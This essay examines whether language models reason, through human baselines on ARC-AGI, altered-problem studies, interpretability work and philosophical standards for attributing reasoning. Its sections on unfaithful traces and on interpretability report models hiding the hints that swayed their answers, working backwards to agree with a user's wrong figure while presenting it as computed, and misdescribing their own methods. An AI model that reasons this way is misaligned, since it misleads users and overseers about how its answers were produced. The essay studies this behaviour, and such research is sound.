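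The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how it is calculated. Over all the tasks tried, including those later dropped, people solved 62% of the grids they attempted. On the tasks that were kept, the figure was 66%, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues averaged by task. A model that scores 70% could therefore be above the human average by one measure, below it by another, and 30 points short of "human level" if that means 100%. The averages may also understate what people can do, because looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and people paid $5 per solution had a good reason to skip the hard tasks.

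The models may have benefited from more practice here than the participants, who had a short tutorial. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers, its reasoning trace included the names of the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The foundation, which runs the tests, concludes that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

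ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a reference, which *Schema* (2026) explains is the number people needed on their first time through the game. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who finishes a level with twice as many actions as the reference gets about a quarter of the credit, and one who needs ten times as many gets about 1%.

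This makes the headline comparison misleading. The foundation wrote that people can solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The first figure is the share of games that people can finish, and the second measures efficiency. The models did badly, but a person who finished every game slowly would also score well below 100%.

In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that does not depend on which company made the model, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The games and the human reference were the same, so which score to compare with people depends on whether those features count as part of the test-taker.

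### The model alone or the model with its tools

There is a good case for removing as much of the scaffold as possible when testing whether a model reasons, because programmers can put part of the solution into the scaffold. MAKER's designers did this when they decided what counted as a step. An examiner testing whether a pupil can multiply takes away the calculator for the same reason. Companies also build scaffolds to suit their own models, so two scores may differ because one company has better programmers.

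One argument for letting models use tools is that people are allowed to use them. Hardly anyone does long calculations without paper, and nobody thinks the paper does the reasoning. It is also hard to define the model alone, since even a simple chatbot needs a program that runs the network again for each token. Without that program, no one could test the network on a list of moves.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with much of this second argument. It doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so an agent can write a program that imitates the game, search through thousands of moves in it, and submit only the best ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, and on those it typically used 23% fewer actions than the human reference. A person's planning doesn't count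 as actions either, but a person can't plan thousands of moves. However, the agent had to learn how the game works before its program could help.

A reasonable way to judge an aid is by who supplied its content. Paper holds only what a person writes on it, so a file of notes that the model writes for itself is a fair equivalent. A ready-made solver or hints from the engineers are closer to a crib sheet. A program that the model writes falls in between, because the model supplies the method but the computer, unlike paper, carries it out without mistakes. The fair comparison is then with people who can program and have a computer, but few studies of puzzles have included such people.

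By this rule, 99.9% is the better figure to compare with people if OpenAI's features only store and shorten the model's own notes, because people remember the earlier levels without help. If the features contain advice about how to play such games, 99.9% is not the better figure. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to rank Astra against other companies' models.

Experiments can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) runs GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in four versions of an agent on the same games. When the model stays the same and the score changes, the scaffold accounts for the difference. Researchers could also run a weak model in the best scaffold, where a high score would mean that most of the performance came from the scaffold.

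### Tests made for people

Even under identical conditions, the same answer from a person and a model may be evidence of different things. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one, so a teacher needs to ask only a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that asking only a few questions works because people misunderstand things in consistent ways. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will reveal the mistake.

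They state the idea formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that says, for each possible example or definition x, whether it is right. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept, but a model might answer all of them correctly and still be wrong elsewhere in a way no person would be. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

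In their example, GPT-4o gives a correct explanation of an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it answers that the words don't rhyme.

To find out how common this is, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for recognizing examples, but on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing, so the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

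These are high rates for a system that can recite the definition. But the argument also depends on people doing much better, and Mancoridis and colleagues report no human scores on the same tasks. They say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, one of the tasks in the study. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) and still miss it in a stranger's story. Ying and colleagues found low agreement between people and official answers, which is a reason to measure human performance on these tasks instead of assuming it.

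Stating a definition correctly may also be poor evidence that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times. They therefore tried requiring several correct uses as well as the definition, and found that the models' later answers were only modestly more reliable. This result supports their argument better than their main result does, because it doesn't depend on definitions alone.

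"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" proves that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test would still work if models misunderstood haikus in ways that no person does, as long as each such misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on some keystone question.

This work applies to models' low scores as much as to their high ones, though critics usually cite it against the high ones. If a person can't count the letters in "strawberry", a teacher can safely conclude that the person can't do algebra either, because people learn to count long before they learn algebra. A model may be able to do algebra even if it can't count the letters. Anyone who accepts that a model's good answers on human tests can be misleading should be just as careful about drawing conclusions from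 a failed puzzle.

### A checklist for human comparisons

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, lists what to state about the people in a comparison. The first four questions below and the last one follow that list. The fifth comes from Ying and colleagues.

- How many people took part, what were their qualifications, and how did the researchers recruit them?
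- Which statistic represents them? If it is not the average, or the same statistic as for the model, what is the reason?
- What could they use during the test, and under what conditions did they work?
- How did their test differ from the model's?
- Do people agree with the official answers?
- If no people took part, why not, and what replaces them?

Lampinen's objection falls under the fourth question, which covers practice and feedback as much as wording. Under the second question, anyone who quotes 100% as the human score on ARC-AGI-2 would have to explain why a model that takes the test alone should match a group.

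The Apple puzzle study and Jiang and Zhai's test of competence both fall under the last question, because neither tested people. For the Tower of Hanoi, a small, inexpensive study could fill this gap. Researchers could give a few dozen volunteers who know the procedure some paper, two hours and a payment for each correct list, then measure how often they write out all 255 moves without a mistake.

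## Evidence about how the answers are produced

Even a fair comparison of scores doesn't show how the model and the people reached their answers. A pupil who saw the exam paper in advance and a pupil who worked everything out may both score 95%. To tell them apart, a teacher can change the questions, set a problem whose answer nobody knows, or ask both pupils to explain their work. Researchers have tried all three methods on language models, and they can also examine the network while it produces an answer.

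### The same problem with other numbers

Changing a problem can help distinguish recall from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that recalls an answer should tend to repeat it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail if the question is only reworded. A model that works out its answer should change it when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does.

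In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed.

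Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered accuracy far more. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

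The finding about changed names and numbers has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the drop is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant drop in only eight. In several cases, larger numbers in the new versions explained part or all of the drop. Among the models with a robust drop, some were weak at arithmetic and others lost track of which number belonged to which quantity. Only two seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

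The drop on the kiwi problems is too large to dismiss in this way, but recall doesn't explain it well. A model that replayed the solution to the original problem would have ignored the remark and got the right answer. The mistake looks more like a habit of using every number in the text, which usually works because school problems seldom contain anything irrelevant. Children have this habit too. Around 1980, mathematics educators in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them used the numbers to work out an age.

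### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, created what they called counterfactual tasks by changing the rules of familiar tasks instead of the details. In one, a model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, so their sum, eighty-one, is written as 100. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

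GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Misunderstanding the notation doesn't explain most of this drop, since the model could name the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time. Its accuracy also fell on the other ten tasks. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time in normal chess, but only 53.6% of the time, little better than guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places.

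GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity helped. But 16 worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%. Base 9 has more than 5,000 possible sums of two-digit numbers, so the examples can't have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have had most of the procedure already and applied it unreliably. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting "co-exist in a continuum".

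Wu and colleagues also admit that an altered task may simply be harder. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may need two steps instead of one, first recalling the note in the usual key and then converting it. *MemoReason* (2026) raises a similar objection to later tests that compare questions about real documents with different questions about invented ones. Its own test keeps the task the same and changes only the familiarity of the people and things in it. Wu and colleagues expected that people with enough time would cope with the new rules, but did not test this on anyone.

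### What newer models do

Planning puzzles once gave sceptics their best evidence of this kind. Models could solve some problems about stacking blocks, but almost none after researchers replaced the ordinary words, in some versions with random strings of letters. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a blog post from 2024, called this the strongest sign that larger models would not overcome this limitation, though it noted that the reworded problems would have baffled people too. Eighteen months later, the author wrote that essentially all the specific evidence that had seemed most compelling had stopped holding for the best models within four months.

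*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) repeated the test on problems from an international planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems when arbitrary symbols replaced the meaningful names, almost as many as Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program which names don't affect. Some early language models had solved none. Gemini may have recognized a familiar type of puzzle despite the symbols. If so, it was using an abstract pattern, as people do when they apply a known method to a new case.

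Models still have trouble with some hypothetical questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to trace the long-term consequences of imagined changes to the world. All of them were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. These questions are open-ended, so scoring them, unlike scoring sums in base 9, requires a judgment about what a good answer should include.

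### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are a stronger test than altered ones, which still resemble problems with known solutions, because there should be no solution for the model to recall. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 that were still open, and the model solved two in a run with a fixed budget.

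The 66 failures are almost no evidence against reasoning, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, and even a system that reasoned very well would probably fail at most of them. The two successes are much stronger evidence for reasoning, since a system that could only repeat known solutions would have solved none.

But a problem can be listed as open because nobody noticed its published solution. Feng and colleagues, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), used Google's model to go through 700 Erdős problems marked as open in an online database. They settled 13, but eight of those already had published solutions. They warn that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone recognizing it. Anyone who claims that a model solved an open problem therefore has to search the literature as well as check the proof.

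If the solution is new, the model can't have recalled it. It may well have recalled the techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and their proofs mostly combine known techniques in new ways. Blind trial and error is also unlikely, because even a one-page proof has so many possible alternatives that something must have guided the choice of steps. The result leaves open what guided it, and whether the same model reasons about other subjects, such as rental contracts.

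### Invalid arguments with the right answer

Anyone who can solve a problem should usually be able to tell whether someone else's solution makes sense. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested nine reasoning models on both solving problems and judging solutions. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the argument but kept the final answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, deleted a premise from the question, or substituted a circular argument. The models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade. A group of 195 people did the same tasks.

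| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accepting a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Rejecting a bad argument with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Rejecting a bad argument with the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score in the last row, GPT-5 got 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. Most models were worse than people at this task, although all of them were better than people at solving the problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people saw only the easier problems. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, so they may have rejected some flawed ones out of general suspicion, without finding the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did better than people at both accepting sound solutions and rejecting flawed ones.

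Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites invented laws, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also includes the remark that 20 and its double make 60. GPT-6 Astra treated that remark as an equation and gave the solution full marks. The researchers call this a rationalization, but a generous teacher might also have given full marks, since the remark does show that 20 is right. People also did little better than chance at noticing a missing step, perhaps because ordinary written solutions often skip steps.

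The researchers then looked inside four models whose internals are public. In GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier that predicted a solution's validity from the network's activity was about 89% accurate when the model had graded the solution correctly, but worse than chance when the model had accepted a flawed one. However, the classifier had learned only from cases in which the model's verdict was correct. It may therefore have learned to predict the model's upcoming verdict rather than the solution's validity, which would explain why it failed when the verdict was wrong. So the result doesn't show that the model detected the flaw and accepted the solution anyway.

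A further experiment gives clearer evidence of the cause. The researchers recorded a model's activity while it read a copy of the solution whose final answer was too high by one. They then inserted this activity at the position of the answer while the model graded the original. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts that had accepted a flawed argument, depending on the model. The models had therefore accepted the argument partly because its final answer was right. This is a difficulty for accounts on which a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, because it suggests that the models sometimes judge that support by the conclusion itself.

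### Traces that leave out the cause

Each step of a reasoning trace may follow from the last even though something else produced the answer, in which case the trace is valid but unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

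Another way to test a trace is to check whether the answer depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way and called a trace "decorative" if its steps made little difference to the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason in writing, 91% to 93% of the steps were necessary on school mathematics.

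A decorative step isn't necessarily a pretence. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models can reliably follow a chain of five or six facts without writing anything down. A model that can do this doesn't need to write out its steps on an easy problem, just as an adult asked to show her working for 12 × 5 may write it down after she has the answer. Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the problem is too long for it to solve without them.

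People's accounts of their own thinking can be unfaithful too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their judgments and instead offer a plausible theory. Outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to guess the same reasons as the people in it.

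If the shoppers can reason despite giving unfaithful explanations, then an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a system can't reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers, and the trace is supposed to help produce the answer. A closer human case is a pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out working that leads to it.

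Unfaithfulness weakens traces as evidence for both sides. A defender can't prove that a model reasons by pointing to a sensible trace. Iman Mirzadeh's claim that the models' process is not logical has the same weakness, because he based it on what they write.

### Tracing an answer through the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to observe more directly how a model produces its answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that is easier to interpret because its units often correspond to recognizable ideas. They then traced how these units affected one another as the model answered.

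Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated units related to Texas, which combined with units related to capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should have made no difference. The model therefore used an intermediate idea, Texas, that was not in the question, without writing it down. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can depend on both inference and association.

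Another prompt asked for 36 + 59. One group of units estimated the sum, while another computed its final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these results determine the answer, since a sum that is between 88 and 97, say, and ends in 5 must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had apparently learned this explanation from text written by people, but learned a different method for doing the addition.

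In a third case, a user asked for help with a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, and said they had got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine. Like the copying pupil, it worked backwards from the 4 to a value that would produce it, and presented that value as the result of a calculation. The researchers could see this in the network as well as infer it from the answer.

These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network only approximates the original. The Dallas case shows that a model can make a two-step inference internally, but not how often it produces answers this way.

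### Must the method be the human one?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model's method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model lacks genuine competence, however well it performs, if its method differs substantially from ours. Someone who says that Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't really adding 36 and 59, because few people add them that way, is making this assumption. An unfamiliar procedure that works for every sum meets their standard, but a huge table of memorized sums doesn't, because it is no use for a sum that isn't in it.

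Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add hours on a clock and found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using formulas from trigonometry. Few people would add 9 and 5 that way, but the method also gave correct answers for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. The network's use of cosines therefore seems a poor reason to say that it couldn't do these sums.

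A critic can accept all this and still object that many of the models' methods are worse than ours because they fail on unfamiliar cases. Haiku, for example, adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, which is enough for two-digit numbers. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be correct to within about ten, so it would no longer be rough, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. A model that could add only by estimating would understand less about addition than a child who can carry.

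This objection is sound. It compares the method with the task instead of with people, so it isn't chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf could accept it, since their standard is generality. Tests then have to show how generally each method works and whether the model has others. Haiku may be able to carry digits correctly when it writes out the steps, even if it doesn't carry them internally.

People's methods also have limits. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions has simple rules, but people can hardly play it in their heads. We tend to judge whether a new problem is a fair test of general reasoning or a trick by how easy we find it ourselves.

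Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought is the only sensible standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they think these should guide what researchers look for, not set conditions that a model must meet. If the definition of an ability included how a brain carries it out, no computer could have that ability, and experiments would be pointless.

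### "Just next-token prediction"

Some critics think that experiments are unnecessary because of what language models are. Their argument, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, can be put as follows:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. A system that only predicts the next token does not reason.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

The first premise can be about training or about what the finished model does. As a claim about training, it leaves out the later stages, although most of the data and computing power still goes into prediction, as Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. As a claim about the finished model, it is true in the sense that each pass through the network produces a prediction or choice of the next token. But this describes only the output. A chess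 player also chooses only the next move each turn, and she may still have a plan.

Only the second premise needs a defence, and people often give none. Hussain and colleagues compare the argument to calling people "just next-child producers" because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. That simple criterion still produced brains that can do algebra. They accept that the comparison isn't exact, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text, but it shows that a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. The Dallas example is more direct evidence against the premise, because the model predicted "Austin" partly by inferring that the state was Texas.

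If the critic replies that such an inference is still only prediction, then prediction can include reasoning and the second premise is false. If the critic means prediction without inference, the first premise needs evidence from inside the network.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that training on prediction biases a model toward probable text, and that this bias can override the procedure a task requires. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same. The bias resembles people's tendency to favour believable conclusions. It helps to predict where a model will go wrong, but it doesn't show that the model had no procedure.

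Critics sometimes say instead that a model is just reproducing patterns from its training data. Hussain and colleagues reply that these critics rarely show how much a model relies on memory, or explain why relying on memory is incompatible with thinking, since people also use memory in reasoning tasks. The altered problems provide some of the missing evidence, showing that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar conditions but also had a procedure that worked much better after a few examples.

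## Standards for attributing reasoning

Two people can accept every result described so far and still disagree about whether GPT-5 reasons, because they start from different defaults. One assumes that a machine doesn't reason until someone shows that it does, while the other takes apparent reasoning at face value until someone gives grounds for doubt. Psychologists who study animals have argued about the same choice of default for more than a century.

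### Morgan's dog and de Waal's warning

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down the rule that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Psychologists now call this Morgan's canon. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the dog push his head through the railings in various places, lift the latch once by accident, and only slowly learn where to push. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

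For language models, the lower faculty is usually recall and the higher one is reasoning. Codex's program for the Tower of Hanoi came with a link to a Wikipedia page containing a solution. Recall explains most of that success, so under the canon it should be attributed to recall, which is sensible. A correct proof of something nobody had proved before can be attributed to reasoning under the canon, because recall doesn't explain it.

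The canon applies only if the lower faculty explains the behaviour. "It probably saw something similar" is a guess until someone finds the similar text or shows that the model fails without it. A model also can't store all of its training text. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text at least 30 times as much. As Gilestro accepts, the model can still have memorized particular passages and test questions, so recall remains a possible explanation for any single answer.

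The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against the opposite mistake of rejecting humanlike explanations of animal behaviour in advance. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for it in the 1990s. He argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they have similar motives. Gilestro, who studies insects, extends the warning to machines, arguing that if flexible behaviour is evidence of intelligence in crows and bees, it should also be evidence, though not proof, of intelligence in a computer.

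De Waal's argument is somewhat weaker for computers than for apes because it depends on kinship. Chimpanzees and people inherited much of their psychology from the same ancestors. A language model has no such ancestors, and the obvious source of its resemblance to us is the human writing it learned from.

One of Gilestro's animal examples doesn't depend on kinship. In a 2017 experiment, bumblebees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. On their own, the observers rolled the nearest ball, although the trained bee had rolled one farther away, so they had learned something more general than the movement they saw. Altered problems similarly test whether a model has learned something more general than the solutions it saw.

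A default assumption only sets the starting odds, and it matters less as evidence accumulates. Gilestro asks readers to imagine that the same language model had arrived on an alien probe, with no record of how it was built, and suspects that many would then think it more likely to be intelligent. Gilestro also says that the record is evidence. Knowing that a system has read thousands of exam answers justifies discounting its exam results, but not ignoring its results on other tasks.

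### Signs of an unfair denial

In what Gilestro calls the mimicry trap, people have already decided that a certain kind of being lacks an ability, so when it does something that would normally count as evidence of the ability, they call it imitation and keep their view. Gilestro writes about intelligence in general, but the diagnosis applies to reasoning too.

The reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, is a historical example. In 1772 printers there refused her poems because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and certified that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Probably no poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with language models concerns only the form of the argument, and that nothing in the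 debate about these models compares with the wrong done to enslaved people.

Any one of these signs is enough for the diagnosis:

- The critic can't name a finding that would change her mind.
- She says that the system lacks a quality that nobody could observe.
- Her conclusion follows from what the system is, regardless of what it does.

Other signs count only if she relies on them wholesale:

- She wouldn't apply the same standard to people.
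- She rejects a test once a system has passed it.
- She objects to how the system gets its results and ignores the results themselves.
- She treats learning from examples as cheating, although people learn from examples too.

The trouble with unobservable qualities is easy to state in terms of odds. Suppose a critic holds that real reasoning and perfect imitation would produce exactly the same behaviour and the same activity inside the network. Then, for any evidence at all,

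P(evidence | real reasoning) / P(evidence | imitation) = 1

If someone expects the same results whether or not a model reasons, no experiment can change her odds that it does, because every result multiplies those odds by 1. Nobody can see an electron, but positing electrons changes the results physicists predict.

Gilestro is right to treat the last four signs more leniently. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after models had done well on it, but the company had found faulty tests and leaked problems, which are good reasons to drop any test. An objection to how a system works can also be sound, as it is for Block's lookup machine.

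Gilestro cites a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues as an example of a double standard. In the study, six language models and a group of non-experts judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet Loru and colleagues said the models showed an illusion of knowledge. They could reasonably answer that a model may have picked up a newspaper's reputation without being able to assess its reporting, but the same applies to a person who trusts a newspaper because everyone else does.

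To find out whether a critic is in the trap, Gilestro suggests asking her to suppose that models keep improving as they have for five years, and to say at what point she would concede that they are doing more than mimicking. Her answer must describe a test that someone could run, and she must commit to it before the results come in. The same result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. "When it solves 80 of 100 newly written logic puzzles that most adults can solve" is an acceptable answer, even if others would choose a different number, but "when it genuinely understands" is not, because it describes no test.

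Gilestro mainly criticises Luciano Floridi, who has argued that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of a text. Together, these premises imply that the models aren't intelligent, whatever they do. Floridi needs no evidence to define intelligence this way, but his premise about what the models process is a factual claim, and Gilestro asks what finding would show it to be false. Gilestro would withdraw the criticism if Floridi or a supporter named such a finding.

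Many sceptical positions pass this test. A sceptic may hold that a model's words have no connection to perception and action, or that benchmarks reward skill at taking tests. Gilestro counts such positions as legitimate if the sceptic says which further property she requires, why it belongs to intelligence rather than to, say, consciousness, and what evidence would reveal it. Someone can also withhold judgement if she can say what would settle the question for her. For reasoning, the objection about benchmarks matters most, and it is easy to check with new problems.

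Defenders of reasoning in models can make the same mistake if they excuse every failure. Gilestro thinks the burden of proof has shifted to those who flatly deny that models are intelligent, but also suggests asking which failures would justify withdrawing the attribution. Anyone who claims that models reason should be able to answer that question.

### Three positions on mental words

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, takes the most cautious position. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warned that the better these systems become at imitating human language, the more tempted people are to see them as human. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to the temptation. One danger, he writes in the published version, is that users and developers may expect human-level performance on tasks where the system can't provide it.

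*Talking About Large Language Models* states that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. Many readers took this as an argument that prediction rules out thought. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and says the article was about the use and misuse of words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, not about metaphysics. On this view, the word "reasons" should be judged by what it leads people to expect. If someone hears that a model reasons about tax law and assumes it will ask about a missing receipt, as an accountant would, the word has misled them, even if it was true in some sense.

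Caution about using words like "thinks" for language models seems reasonable for now, as advice about communication, because few people have enough experience with a new model to know roughly what to expect from it. Gilestro objects that people use the same words for animals whose brains nobody understands any better than these models. But a dog owner who says "he thinks we're going out" has lived with dogs and knows roughly what they will do.

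Grzankowski and colleagues defend a middle position, which they call modest inflationism. People naturally describe models in mental terms, and they treat this as evidence that such descriptions are true, though further findings can overturn it. Science often corrects an everyday category without abolishing it. Biologists decided that kelp is not a plant, but kept most of what people had called plants. Similarly, a theory of belief that rejects everything people say about models needs to justify doing so. Findings can also count against every mental description of a particular system. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, impressed some of its users, but nobody who knows how it worked now credits it with a mind.

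They more readily attribute a mental state to a model if a plausible theory sets few requirements for that state. On one such theory, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Human belief may involve more than this, but a model that met these conditions would still have a minimal kind of belief, which they regard as a real mental state and not just a matter of definition. They are much more cautious about states that seem to require a richly integrated mind, such as consciousness, moral agency and "rational deliberation".

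Reasoning falls on both sides of that line. In a minimal sense, a system reasons if states that represent the premises lead it to the conclusion because of what they represent. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done this when it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Full deliberation would include weighing considerations against each other and knowing why one outweighs the others. Modest inflationism would therefore support "the model inferred that the state was Texas" much more readily than "the model deliberated about it".

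Cappelen and Dever (2025) go furthest, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. In their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and choose answers to fit questions can reason. They offer these links as strong evidence, not definitions, so a model might be an exception.

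Cappelen and Dever defend the first observation by pointing out that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, such as refrigerators. They would put our accuracy well above 99%. But until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so this record is little evidence of how well we judge fluent machines. They reply that we don't just look for human bodies, since we readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. These cases support their view less than they seem to, because the author of a story decides that its creatures have minds, so readers can't be wrong to agree.

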